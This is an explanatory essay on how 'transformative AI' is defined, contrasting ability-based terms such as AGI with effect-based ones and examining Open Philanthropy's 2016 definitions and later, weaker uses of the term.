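# Defining transformative AI: shallow and strong senses, and Open Philanthropy's definition

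## Two ways to define advanced AI: by ability and by effect

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that brings about a large change in society. The term defines AI by the size of that change, whereas the more familiar approach is to define AI by what it can do, usually compared with a human. The best-known term of that kind is artificial general intelligence (AGI). TAI became widely used after 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used it for AI that would bring on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers have since used the term for much smaller changes, and many people treat TAI and AGI as synonyms. The term is unrelated to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

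A system can fit one of the two terms without fitting the other. Suppose a company builds a machine that can do laboratory research in medicine and nothing else. It chooses a hypothesis, designs the experiment, directs the robots, reads the results and starts again, with no scientist involved. Hospitals and drug makers adopt its findings, and new treatments that would have taken thirty years at the former pace arrive in ten. This machine is a narrow task-complete system, meaning that it does every step of one kind of work unaided and has little ability outside it.

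The machine is not AGI on any common definition, because it fails at most of what an ordinary adult can do. Whether it is transformative depends on how much change we mean by the word. It qualifies if lasting change in one important sector is enough. If we mean a second industrial revolution, it qualifies only if faster medicine went on to alter the economy and daily life as deeply as factories did.

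The case is hypothetical. The nearest real system is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it has predicted more than 200 million structures, in some ways the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of experiments. But AlphaFold does only one step of the work, and biologists do the rest.

### Definitions by ability

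AGI is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI, and their proposed standards vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a much higher standard. It defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which the chapter acknowledges no single person can do.

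Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make their definition measurable. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. They scored only these two models, so the figures describe the state of the art in late 2025 at best.

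The total score is the weakest part of the scheme, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn. A system could reach 90% with a zero for memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would cripple it in real work. They also grant that equal weights are one choice among many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival AGI definitions, notes that the definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when a person prompts it.

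Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a profile of abilities instead of a single score. They divide cognition into ten faculties and would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The profile shows what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat the median person on all ten, or fall below the median on one and excel on the rest. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They also judge existing tests inadequate for this purpose, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

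Surveys that ask AI experts when machines will overtake people use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition has changed. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about machines that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, defined it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the later definition includes cost, a machine that operated more skilfully than any surgeon but cost ten times as much would not meet it.

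Most writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, calls this by far the highest bar of the common terms, but adds that it might be reached soon after the others if AI systems began to improve AI.

All these definitions are capability-based: they concern what an AI system can do. A system could meet one of them before it had any effect on society. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) makes this explicit. It asked 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", the stage at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

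### Definitions by effect

An effect-based definition classifies AI by what it does to the world, so whether a system meets it depends mostly on adoption. Prices, laws, habits and the willingness of hospitals or firms to reorganise all affect adoption, and the same AI could transform one country but not another.

Evaluators can test an AI system's abilities in a laboratory before its release, but its effects become visible only afterwards, sometimes decades later. Effects are also harder to quantify. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might come after human-level AI, treats progress mainly as a rise in a theoretical score, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks. It describes the progress of society as very important but leaves measuring it far outside the study's scope.

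An effect-based definition requires no theory of intelligence, and it does not exclude machines with unusual or uneven abilities in advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer TAI to AGI for that reason. They argue that terms such as AGI and HLMI focus concern on systems that resemble people, although AI well short of human-level ability could change society enormously. An effect can be confirmed only after it happens, and they partly avoid this problem by counting any AI with the *potential* for a given change. Anyone who applies the definition early must therefore predict the effect, with little to go on except the system's abilities.

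Economists defined a category of technology by its effects long before the debate about AI. A general-purpose technology starts with much room for improvement and eventually comes into wide use, with many applications and many spillovers into other fields. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take that definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors. Electricity is the standard example, and the steam engine and the computer also qualify. Nuclear weapons do not, even though they permanently changed warfare, because their effects were mostly limited to one part of life.

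In "general-purpose technology", the economists' term, "general" describes how many sectors a technology reaches. In "artificial general intelligence", it describes how many kinds of task one system can perform. Electricity is general only in the first sense, since it performs no intellectual tasks, and a versatile machine that nobody used would be general only in the second. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality alone does not drive change across society. A technology must also improve over time, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions.

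Effect-based definitions differ mainly in how large the effect must be, and two readings of "transformative" matter most. In the strong sense, AI is transformative only if the change is on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, as in Karnofsky's 2016 text. In the shallow sense, a lasting change in one sector may be enough, or a change as wide as the one electricity brought. "Strong" and "shallow" are shorthand for two groups of definitions, not established terms. A change that is transformative only in the shallow sense can still be large. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who divide the range into three levels, place electricity below the top one because electricity by itself did not change the long-run trends in measures of human welfare as the industrial revolution did.

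### Four kinds of term and three purposes

Ability and effect do not exhaust the ways of defining advanced AI. Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collected 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorted them into four groups:

- **Form.** These terms describe what kind of system the AI is, for instance whether it is general-purpose or humanlike. AGI and superintelligence belong to this group.
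- **Pathway.** These describe how engineers would build it. Examples are an AI that rewrites itself into ever better versions, a digital copy of a human brain, or a model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power.
- **Effect on society.** TAI and the general-purpose technology belong to this group.
- **Dangerous or otherwise critical capability.** These terms mark the point at which a system can do some particular thing of great consequence, such as designing weapons or copying itself across the internet, however limited it is elsewhere.

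The first and fourth groups are based on capability, and the third is based on effect. The second is based on neither, because how a system is built does not establish what it can do or what happens when people use it.

Maas distinguishes three purposes a definition can serve, rather than looking for the best of the 101. Scientists who want to build advanced AI need to agree on a goal and the steps towards it, so terms for its form and pathway suit them. Scholars who study its consequences are better off with terms for its effects or risks. Lawmakers who want to regulate it need a term that officials can apply to a particular system, preferably before its release.

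His position on this last purpose, regulation, shifts slightly. He first names both societal effects and capabilities as useful bases for it. Later he warns that officials may be able to judge effects only in retrospect, once a set of models has spread through the economy, and he ends by calling the critical-capability terms perhaps the most promising basis for law. The warning is hard to answer, because by the time regulators had proof of an industrial revolution, it would be too late to shape it.

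The groups also overlap. Maas puts HLMI under critical capabilities because of its economic importance, although it is at least as broad as most versions of AGI. He puts OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", under effects on society, although its wording describes an ability. Any sorting would leave some overlap, because many of the definitions deliberately combine ability and effect.

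### Breadth of ability and size of effect

Mixing the two kinds of definition is sometimes harmful. In 2024, reporters described a contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion (in profit according to Hendrycks and colleagues, in revenue according to Keep the Future Human). This gives a term for general ability a purely financial test. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without any general intelligence, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete. TAI, a term for effect, is also sometimes defined by ability alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list of TAI definitions includes one by Michael Horowitz from 2018, which covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and mentions no effect.

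Advanced AI can be defined by how wide a range of tasks it can do or by how much it changes the world, and these are separate scales.

| | Little lasting change | Large lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ability | A chess program | The laboratory machine that triples the pace of medicine (hypothetical) |
| General ability | Gato, a DeepMind research model that performs many unrelated tasks | A "virtual professional" in wide use, able to do most remote jobs (hypothetical) |

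The two definitions agree in two of the cells. A chess program is narrow and has had little effect outside chess. The researcher Ajeya Cotra gave the virtual professional as an example of a system with a revolutionary impact, and many people would also call it AGI because it could do most office work. People who think only of these two cases can use AGI and TAI interchangeably without noticing a difference.

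The disagreements come from the other two cells. Gato can play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm with a single network, and AISafety.info reports that some people call such systems AGI for that reason. Most writers keep the term for systems with at least human-level competence in all areas. Gato remained a research result and did not change daily life. The laboratory machine is the reverse case, and someone watching only for general ability would see nothing remarkable in it until the new drugs arrived.

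The 2019 survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* used an effect-based definition, which counted AI as transformative if it replaces humans in at least half of all economically useful work. A single broadly capable system could meet that standard, and so could a group of narrow systems, each made for its own class of tasks.

A highly skilled AI system can still be narrow. The best-known grading scheme, by Morris and colleagues, rates the Go program AlphaGo a "virtuoso" for its play but classes it as narrow. Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised that scheme for treating systems as either general or not, and that they proposed five levels based on the range of tasks a system masters. Gato would rank well below a virtual professional on any such scale, though the table puts both in the same row.

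The columns are even coarser. Nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution would all go on the right, though nuclear weapons remade warfare and the industrial revolution changed the rate at which economies grow. The laboratory machine also belongs on the right, since no one could easily return medicine to its old pace or take back the cures. That is enough to make it transformative in the shallow sense, but whether it is transformative in the strong sense depends on how far the change spreads beyond medicine.

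## Open Philanthropy's definition, clause by clause

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a priority for the year and needed a name for the kind of AI that justified the attention. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave "transformative AI" two definitions. Definition #1 is a single sentence that later writers often quote on its own. Definition #2 lists three conditions and contains most of the detail and difficulties.

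### Why a grantmaker wanted the term

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), their neglect by other funders and the chance that money would help. It also practised "hits-based giving", which accepts that many grants will fail for the sake of a few very large successes. Such a funder wants to know the most extreme outcome possible in each field, even if it is unlikely.

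The largest outcomes Open Philanthropy had considered in US policy were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought some causes needed a larger comparison, so he asked which developments in history had mattered most and whether anything in a given field could compare with them. He thought first of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, because he believed both had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. He expected that most causes would not compare, but he saw a serious possibility that AI would. He thought a change on this scale was not too outlandish to consider, since two had happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300.

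The high bar therefore reflects a funder's interest in outliers, not a known boundary between types of AI. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky listed several developments that could be very important and still fall short of the bar, including self-driving cars, better surveillance and the automation of many jobs. He wanted Open Philanthropy to follow these too, but he believed that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI. He gave transformative AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving within the next 20 years, and even at those odds he judged the stakes high enough for the cause to outrank anything the organisation had taken on in US policy.

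The wording also let Open Philanthropy stay out of some arguments. Karnofsky set aside whether an AI system might have humanlike consciousness or emotions, because the answer does not determine how much the system changes the world. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, described the same motive in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI research podcast AXRP. She said the term was meant to avoid objections that a machine could not love, and to leave open whether advanced AI would be one unified program or something spread across the economy. Cotra admitted that this made the term less concrete. When she and her colleagues discussed strategy, they had more specific pictures in mind, such as one model or a cluster of similar models that together automate a great many tasks.

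Karnofsky had another reason to prefer a term less restrictive than AGI or superintelligence. AI that excels in a few important fields and fails elsewhere might still bring on a revolution, and its benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence. In the companion post, he thought that a globally catastrophic accident, in which an unchecked system pursues a goal its designers did not intend, made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI. Misuse was a broader worry, because any AI that speeds up the development of a very powerful technology could help an authoritarian government or a terrorist group. His view of how soon transformative AI might arrive also depended on there being many routes to it, some of which would not require machines to reproduce most functions of the human brain.

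### Definition #1

Definition #1 covers AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Karnofsky introduced it with the words "Roughly and conceptually" and said that it left a lot of room for judgement.

The word "transition" covers both good and bad changes. A permanent dictatorship that ruled through AI could qualify, and so could an age of abundance. Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly positive, but the definition doesn't require them to be.

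The phrase "comparable to (or more significant than)" sets a minimum but no maximum. How to measure the comparison is a large question. Open Philanthropy soon found that readers pictured something much too small, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

The sentence contains no time limit. Farming took thousands of years to spread and factories took generations, and Karnofsky accepts either revolution as the standard. In the surrounding text, he writes that AI might transform the economy "fundamentally (and possibly quickly)". But *ETAI White Paper* (2024), a Stanford paper on the economics of AI, credits him with a definition in which the transition happens "over a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions. The 2016 definitions don't include that condition. If AI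 remade civilisation gradually over 150 years, the change could satisfy Karnofsky's sentence but would probably fail the Stanford version.

### The three conditions of Definition #2

Karnofsky wrote Definition #2 to show more clearly which developments he would include. AI is transformative under it if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. Science. AI systems are able to do everything that human scientists would have to do, without human help, to develop some new technology. That technology eventually gets wide credit as the most significant driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
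2. Labour. AI systems are able to do the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs, "and/or over 50% of total world wages". They must do so unaided and at a cost in the same range as employing people.
3. AI-centred technology. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its core becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition.

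Karnofsky did not name the conditions, so "science", "labour" and "AI-centred technology" are only shorthand.

The science condition covers inventions even if they contain no AI. For example, an AI system might work out how to build a very cheap and clean source of energy, one of the developments Karnofsky lists as possibly transformative. The power plants could count even if they ran on ordinary control software, because AI brought them about. A network of cameras that recognises every face in a country falls under the AI-centred technology condition instead, because the network itself depends on AI.

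Both of these conditions in Definition #2 end with the same words about a revolution-scale transition, which repeat most of Definition #1. Nobody can confirm either condition until the transition has happened and someone has judged what drove it. In Karnofsky's example of surveillance, AI might greatly reduce the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, but whether that counted as transformative would depend on what happened as a result.

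The science condition is the harder of these two to confirm, because the technology must become "widely credited" as the main driver of the transition. Historians still argue about how much of the industrial revolution was due to coal, high wages, overseas trade or British institutions. If people disagree in the same way about a future transition, an AI system could invent the decisive technology and never meet the condition.

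The condition also has a loophole, because it concerns what AI systems are *capable* of doing in the development of a technology. Suppose human physicists design the new power plant themselves, while an AI system that could have done it alone is used for something else. Read literally, the condition counts the AI as transformative although it contributed nothing to the design. Karnofsky can hardly have meant this, since he justified the condition by saying that such systems would probably accelerate research dramatically. His explanation of "unaided" is clearer. Human scientists might well work alongside the AI to get faster results, but he emphasised the ability to work alone to draw a sharp line between such systems and the AI of 2016.

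The labour condition does not mention a revolution. In principle, evaluators could apply it on the day a system is finished by giving the system the tasks, checking whether it completes them without help, and comparing its cost with wages. The condition is based on capability, although the definition as a whole is based on effects. The wiki entry *Transformative AI* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, contrasts transformative AI with AGI and superintelligence because those terms refer to abilities and this one to effects. The entry then quotes all three conditions, including the labour condition, which refers only to ability.

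Karnofsky made two predictions linking the labour condition to a revolution. He thought that automation on this scale would probably be enough for a major economic transformation. He also expected that a system with such broad abilities would far surpass people in some areas, making it likely to meet one of the other conditions too. Both predictions may be right, but a system can meet the labour condition even if they are wrong.

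Definition #2 was also meant to help people judge, at some future date, whether transformative AI had arrived. Only the labour condition can do that before the answer is widely known.

The condition's fixed date is a sensible precaution. As machines take over old kinds of work, people move into new ones, so a test based on the jobs people hold at the time of testing would keep getting harder to meet. In 1800, for example, most of the world's people worked the land. Machines have since taken over most of that labour in rich countries, yet most adults there still have jobs. Farm machinery in those countries would come close to meeting a 50% threshold based on the jobs of 1800, and would fall short mainly because it needs human drivers. Machines would never pass 50% if the threshold were based on whatever jobs people held when it was applied.

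### Jobs and wages

"And/or" means that a system can meet the labour condition through jobs alone or through wages alone. Because pay is unequal, meeting one threshold can be very different from meeting the other. In an economy of 100 workers where 60 earn 1 unit a year and 40 earn 6, the total wage bill is 60 × 1 + 40 × 6 = 300 units. A system must therefore cover either more than 50 of the jobs or work that pays more than 150 units a year.

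| Work the AI can do | Share of jobs | Share of wages | Meets the labour condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 low-paid jobs | 60% | 60 of 300 = 20% | Yes, through jobs |
| 26 of the 40 high-paid jobs | 26% | 156 of 300 = 52% | Yes, through wages |
| 25 of the 40 high-paid jobs | 25% | 150 of 300 = 50% | No |
| 31 low-paid and 20 high-paid jobs | 51% | 151 of 300 = 50.3% | Yes, through both |

If employers used the system that does all the low-paid work, most people would have to find something else to do, but four-fifths of total pay would be unaffected. Using the one that does 26 high-paid jobs would eliminate more than half of total pay, but about three-quarters of workers would keep their jobs. Neither system would qualify if Karnofsky had written "and" instead of "and/or". The smallest system that could qualify would then do 51 jobs, at least 20 of them high-paid, as in the last row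 of the table.

As in the toy economy, wages in the real world are unevenly divided. A great deal of human work is low-paid farming, building, cleaning and care, much of it in poor countries, while professional and office work in rich countries takes a disproportionate share of wages. Software without a robot body might therefore reach the wage threshold long before any machine reached the jobs threshold. It is not obvious whether software could do so through office work alone. That depends on how the world's wages were divided in 2016.

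The words "tasks that [...] account for" a majority of jobs are ambiguous too. They could mean that AI can do more than half of all jobs in full, or that it can do more than half of the tasks across all jobs. Suppose a system can do 60% of the tasks in every job. It can do most of the paid work in the economy, but it cannot fill a single job. "Unaided" seems to favour the first reading, since somebody must still do the other 40% of each job, but arguably the system does its own 60% without help. Depending on the reading, the arrival date of transformative AI could differ by years.

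### Three hard cases

**A system that does the work at ten times the human cost** fails the labour condition, however good its work is. In a footnote, Karnofsky says he thought that superintelligence, AGI or HLMI would miss Definition #2 only if it could not compete with people on cost. He called this "a fairly minor discrepancy" because computing usually gets cheaper quickly. If the running cost halved every two years, for example, a tenfold gap would close in a little under seven years. That is short compared with the industrial revolution, but long for a government that has to decide now what to do about the system.

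Karnofsky does not specify how far costs can differ and still be in the same range, and whether a system's cost is in range can vary by job. Suppose a system in the toy economy costs 10 units a year whichever worker it replaces. It costs ten times as much as a low-paid worker but only about 1.7 times as much as a high-paid one. If a factor of two is close enough, the system could meet the condition on wages while being far too expensive for most jobs.

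The science condition includes no requirement about cost. An AI scientist that cost ten times as much as a human research team could still qualify. This is sensible because even a very large research budget is tiny compared with the value of a technology on the scale of the steam engine.

The footnote leaves out another way AGI could fail to meet the labour condition. On the definition Karnofsky quotes, AGI has to match people only at *intellectual* tasks, so it might be unable to lay bricks or lift a patient. It would then meet the condition only if the jobs it could do by thinking alone had paid more than half of the world's wages. Cheaper computing would not solve this problem, although better robots might.

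**A system that needs a human at one step.** Suppose a medical system reads scans, makes diagnoses and plans treatment, but a doctor still has to do one check, which takes 5% of the time the whole job used to take. Each doctor could then handle up to 20 times as many patients. The economic effect might be close to that of full automation, even though the system does not work unaided.

Whether the system meets the condition depends on why the hospital keeps the doctor. It fails if the doctor catches errors that the system cannot, but passes if the doctor is there only because the law requires a signature, since the system can then do the whole job. Someone watching the two hospitals at work might see no difference.

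If every job in the economy retained a human step of this size, AI would fill no job unaided, but output per worker could still rise as much as twentyfold. On the whole-job reading, this AI would not meet the labour condition of Definition #2. Definition #1 could include it, because that definition does not require AI to work unaided.

**A capable system that nobody deploys.** Suppose a company builds a system that can do most of the jobs of 2016 cheaply and without help, but never deploys it because it fears lawsuits or the government has banned its use. The system still meets the labour condition, because that condition refers to what AI is capable of. Definition #1 does not apply, since the system has not changed the world.

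Calling an unused machine transformative has some merit for Open Philanthropy's purposes, though it may look absurd. A funder worried about misuse would want to know that such a system existed before anyone stole it, copied it or lifted the ban, but a definition based on effects would not cover the system until it had them. The science and AI-centred technology conditions would not help, because both require a transition that has not happened.

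### Why neither definition implies the other

Karnofsky wrote that "neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other". The system that the company locked away meets Definition #2 but not Definition #1. Conversely, an AI that does 95% of the work of science and depends on human researchers for the remaining 5% would meet Definition #1 if it sped up research enough to cause a second industrial revolution. It could still fail Definition #2, because it would not meet the science condition, which requires doing all the necessary work alone, and need not meet either of the other conditions.

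A second kind of case depends on the difference between setting off a change and being its main cause. To precipitate a change is to bring it on, often suddenly, and the trigger may be small compared with the forces it releases. If an AI failure started a war between great powers and the war remade civilisation, we could fairly say that AI had precipitated the transition, but the war would be its most significant driver. Karnofsky includes dramatic shifts in geopolitical relations among the developments that could be transformative in their own right, so this case is close to his concerns.

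He did claim that anything meeting Definition #2 would "quite likely" meet Definition #1, but he didn't claim the reverse. The claim is almost true by definition for the science and AI-centred technology conditions, since they already require a revolution-scale transition. For the labour condition, it is a prediction that depends on whether employers would adopt the system, whether governments would allow them to, and whether the result would change life as deeply as factories did.

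The gap between the definitions also affects how to read the same post's forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky relied on Definition #2 wherever his forecast needed more detail, but three years later Muehlhauser repeated the figure with only Definition #1. His readers would reasonably take it as the chance that the world will have begun to change by then, but a system could satisfy the labour condition before it has had such effects.

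### The objection to "precipitates"

The verb "precipitates" in Definition #1 causes a separate problem when AI is improving quickly. Stein-Perlman gives a hypothetical example in *Operationalizing timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about which event forecasters should try to predict. In the example, the AI of 2025 would take ten years to bring about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution if all progress stopped there, while the AI of 2026 would take one year.

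On its own, the AI of 2025 would complete the transition in 2035. The AI of 2026 completes it in 2027 instead, so it is the one that precipitates the transition. But the AI of 2025 could also have precipitated one, and would have if better AI hadn't replaced it. Should we call the AI of 2025 transformative?

Stein-Perlman objects that if the term covers both AI that can remake the world within a year and AI that needs a decade, it seems to miss what we care about, because the arrival of the faster kind is far more urgent. Some forecasters also believe that existing AI would be "eventually transformative" even without further progress, although they expect better systems to get there first. On some definitions, these forecasters must conclude that transformative AI is already here.

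If we don't call the 2025 AI transformative, its status depends on events unrelated to the system. If a treaty had halted all AI development at the end of 2025, the same software would have gone on to cause the transition and would have counted as transformative in 2035. Stein-Perlman finds it "weird" that facts about the rest of the world help determine which AI systems qualify.

One reply is to apply the stricter causal language of Definition #2, which requires AI to be the *most significant driver* of the change. If the AI of 2025 works at a steady pace, it completes a tenth of the transition in the year before its successor arrives. The AI of 2026 then completes the rest in about eleven months, so it is clearly the main driver. This settles the example only in hindsight, and it depends on a large jump between two generations. If companies released a slightly better model every few months,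 no single model would account for most of the change.

In that situation it makes more sense to apply the word to AI as a whole. Few people would ask whether Thomas Newcomen's steam engine or James Watt's much more efficient one precipitated the industrial revolution, since steam power developed over decades and each engine built on earlier ones. Karnofsky's definitions allow this reading because they refer to "AI" and "AI systems", never to a particular model. It works well enough for historians, but forecasters still have to name a year, and no single year stands out when a technology develops continuously.

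Cotra's forecasting work adds a deadline. She told Filan that a transformative model is one that, "if you dropped it into the world today", would double the size of the economy within a couple of years and keep accelerating growth from there. On this test the AI of 2025 in Stein-Perlman's example would presumably fail and the AI of 2026 would pass. The test also fixes the world into which we imagine releasing the model, so a later treaty or a better competitor cannot change the result. The result still depends heavily on that world, because a model that could transform an economy full of computers would achieve little in one without electricity. Cotra also assumes that people would use many copies of the model everywhere, which sets aside the problem of a system that nobody deploys.

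The deadline has to be a definite length of time. The Stanford wording, which only requires the transition to be much shorter than the earlier revolutions, would not separate the two generations, because ten years and one year are both far shorter than the time factories and railways took to spread. But any definite limit excludes some AI that would be almost as alarming. With a two-year limit, for example, AI that took three years to transform the world would not count as transformative.

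Another approach is to date the transition from when it became inevitable. Muehlhauser compared the transition to the industrial revolution, whose eventual effects may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810" although most of them came later. On this view, it matters less which generation of AI completes the transition. In the example, the transition was certain by 2025 at the latest, since that year's AI would have completed it without further progress. But this approach leads forecasters who believe in "eventually transformative" AI to the conclusion that Stein-Perlman found unhelpful, and it might push the date back further, to whenever AI progress became unstoppable.

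The complaint about facts outside the system is easier to answer, because Karnofsky deliberately defined transformative AI by its effects, and any such definition depends on the world around the technology. Still, Stein-Perlman is right that this makes the term a poor target for prediction. Stein-Perlman suggests that a good target should track something we care about, be easy to forecast, and perhaps depend only on the properties of the AI. Definition #1 was designed to track something we care about. The labour condition comes closest to meeting the other two criteria, provided forecasters agree on what "tasks" and "cost" mean.

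Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has since published a proposal that avoids choosing a threshold. *Timelines to what* (2026), an essay on its Substack, recommends asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and treating the answer as a spread of years. The essay relies on rough estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives about a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031 but places about 40% of the importance of decisions after 2036. Under this approach, the AI of 2025 and the AI of 2026 would both matter to the extent that people could still influence what happened next, and nobody would have to decide which was transformative.

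## Weaker senses of "transformative"

Within three years of Karnofsky's post, several other writers had given their own definitions of "transformative AI", and most set a lower threshold than his, or none. These writers worked mainly on AI policy and international security, where a change much smaller than the industrial revolution can matter a great deal.

### Rival definitions

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, placed AI systems on a line from narrow programs such as AlphaGo to a superintelligent general AI. He used "transformative AI" for systems in the middle, perhaps closer to the general end, that can do more than one task but fall short of superintelligence. His definition doesn't mention a system's effects, which leads to odd results. DeepMind's Gato qualifies even though it changed very little, while the hypothetical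 laboratory machine doesn't, because it does only one kind of work. A superintelligence doesn't qualify either, however much it changes the world, because it is beyond the middle of the line.

Horowitz did expect narrow AI to have large effects. His article is about how it might alter the balance of military power, and he compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. He cites slides by Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the term "transformative AI". But Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution* does not define the term. It lists "Narrow Transformative Capabilities", such as surveillance and cyber operations, so for Dafoe a capability could be both narrow and transformative, which Horowitz's distinction rules out.

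A few months later, Dafoe (2018) defined TAI in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A radical change in any one of these is enough. An AI that cured most diseases would qualify because of its effect on welfare. One that let a country find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear missiles in a single strike would qualify because of its effect on power, even if nobody became richer. By "advanced" Dafoe meant substantially more capable than the systems of 2018, but not necessarily general. The systems of 2018 therefore do not count, however many firms adopted them.

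He did not say how large a "radical" change is, but in a footnote he noted that existing uses of "transformative" range from "revolutionary impacts" on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution down to the mundane reorganisation of industries, and said that he meant something in between. Elsewhere he wrote of changes comparable to the nuclear revolution "or even" the industrial revolution, which suggests that he would count nuclear weapons as transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, object that this kind of definition is circular, since "radical changes" needs explaining as much as "transformative" does.

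Dafoe used a stronger definition in 2019, in a report he wrote with Baobao Zhang on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Center for the Governance of AI had run the year before. As quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, the report defines TAI as advanced AI systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". The size of the change is close to Karnofsky's, but the definition is weaker than his because "may be" admits any system for which such impacts are a real possibility. Dafoe (2022) went further, writing in a handbook chapter that AI could transform welfare, wealth and power to an extent *greater* than the nuclear or industrial revolution. That was a forecast, not a definition, but readers who know Dafoe's work from different years could easily attach different magnitudes to "transformative".

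Writers in business and government usually set no threshold for calling AI transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite a 2018 Brookings Institution report, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming the World*, as an example of informal use, in which AI is already transforming society. They found that consulting firms write in much the same way about business. Others apply the word to one sector. CNAS, a Washington think tank on defence policy, described a growing perception that AI will be transformative for international security in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), and added that nobody was clear about how.

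| Source | Least change that counts | Admits | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | None, since the definition concerns ability | Gato | The laboratory machine; superintelligence |
| Dafoe (2018) | A possible radical change in welfare, wealth or power | The laboratory machine; AI that makes a nuclear first strike safe | AI that only cuts the cost of call centres |
| Zhang and Dafoe (2019) | A possible impact as profound as the industrial revolution | A system that could replace most workers but that nobody has deployed | AI as important as electricity |
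| Loose business use | Any noticeable change in a firm or sector | AI that only cuts the cost of call centres | Very little |
| Karnofsky's Definition #1 | An actual transition on the scale of either revolution | AI that sets off a second industrial revolution | AI as important as electricity; the undeployed system |

### Practically irreversible change

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone looked for what these uses have in common, drawing on economic history as well as writing about AI. They concluded that the core of the idea is irreversibility, and that a technology is transformative if it contributes to a change in some important part of life that people cannot undo. In their revised paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo the change with the will, knowledge and resources available.

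"Practically" is an improvement because few social changes are literally irreversible. Governments could dismantle every nuclear warhead, but physicists and engineers would still know how to build them, and every military would plan accordingly.

By this test, a harm can be serious without being transformative. A hiring program that discriminates against women may deny thousands of people a job, but employers can withdraw it and courts can order compensation. Many of the harms that dominate public discussion of present-day AI are of this type.

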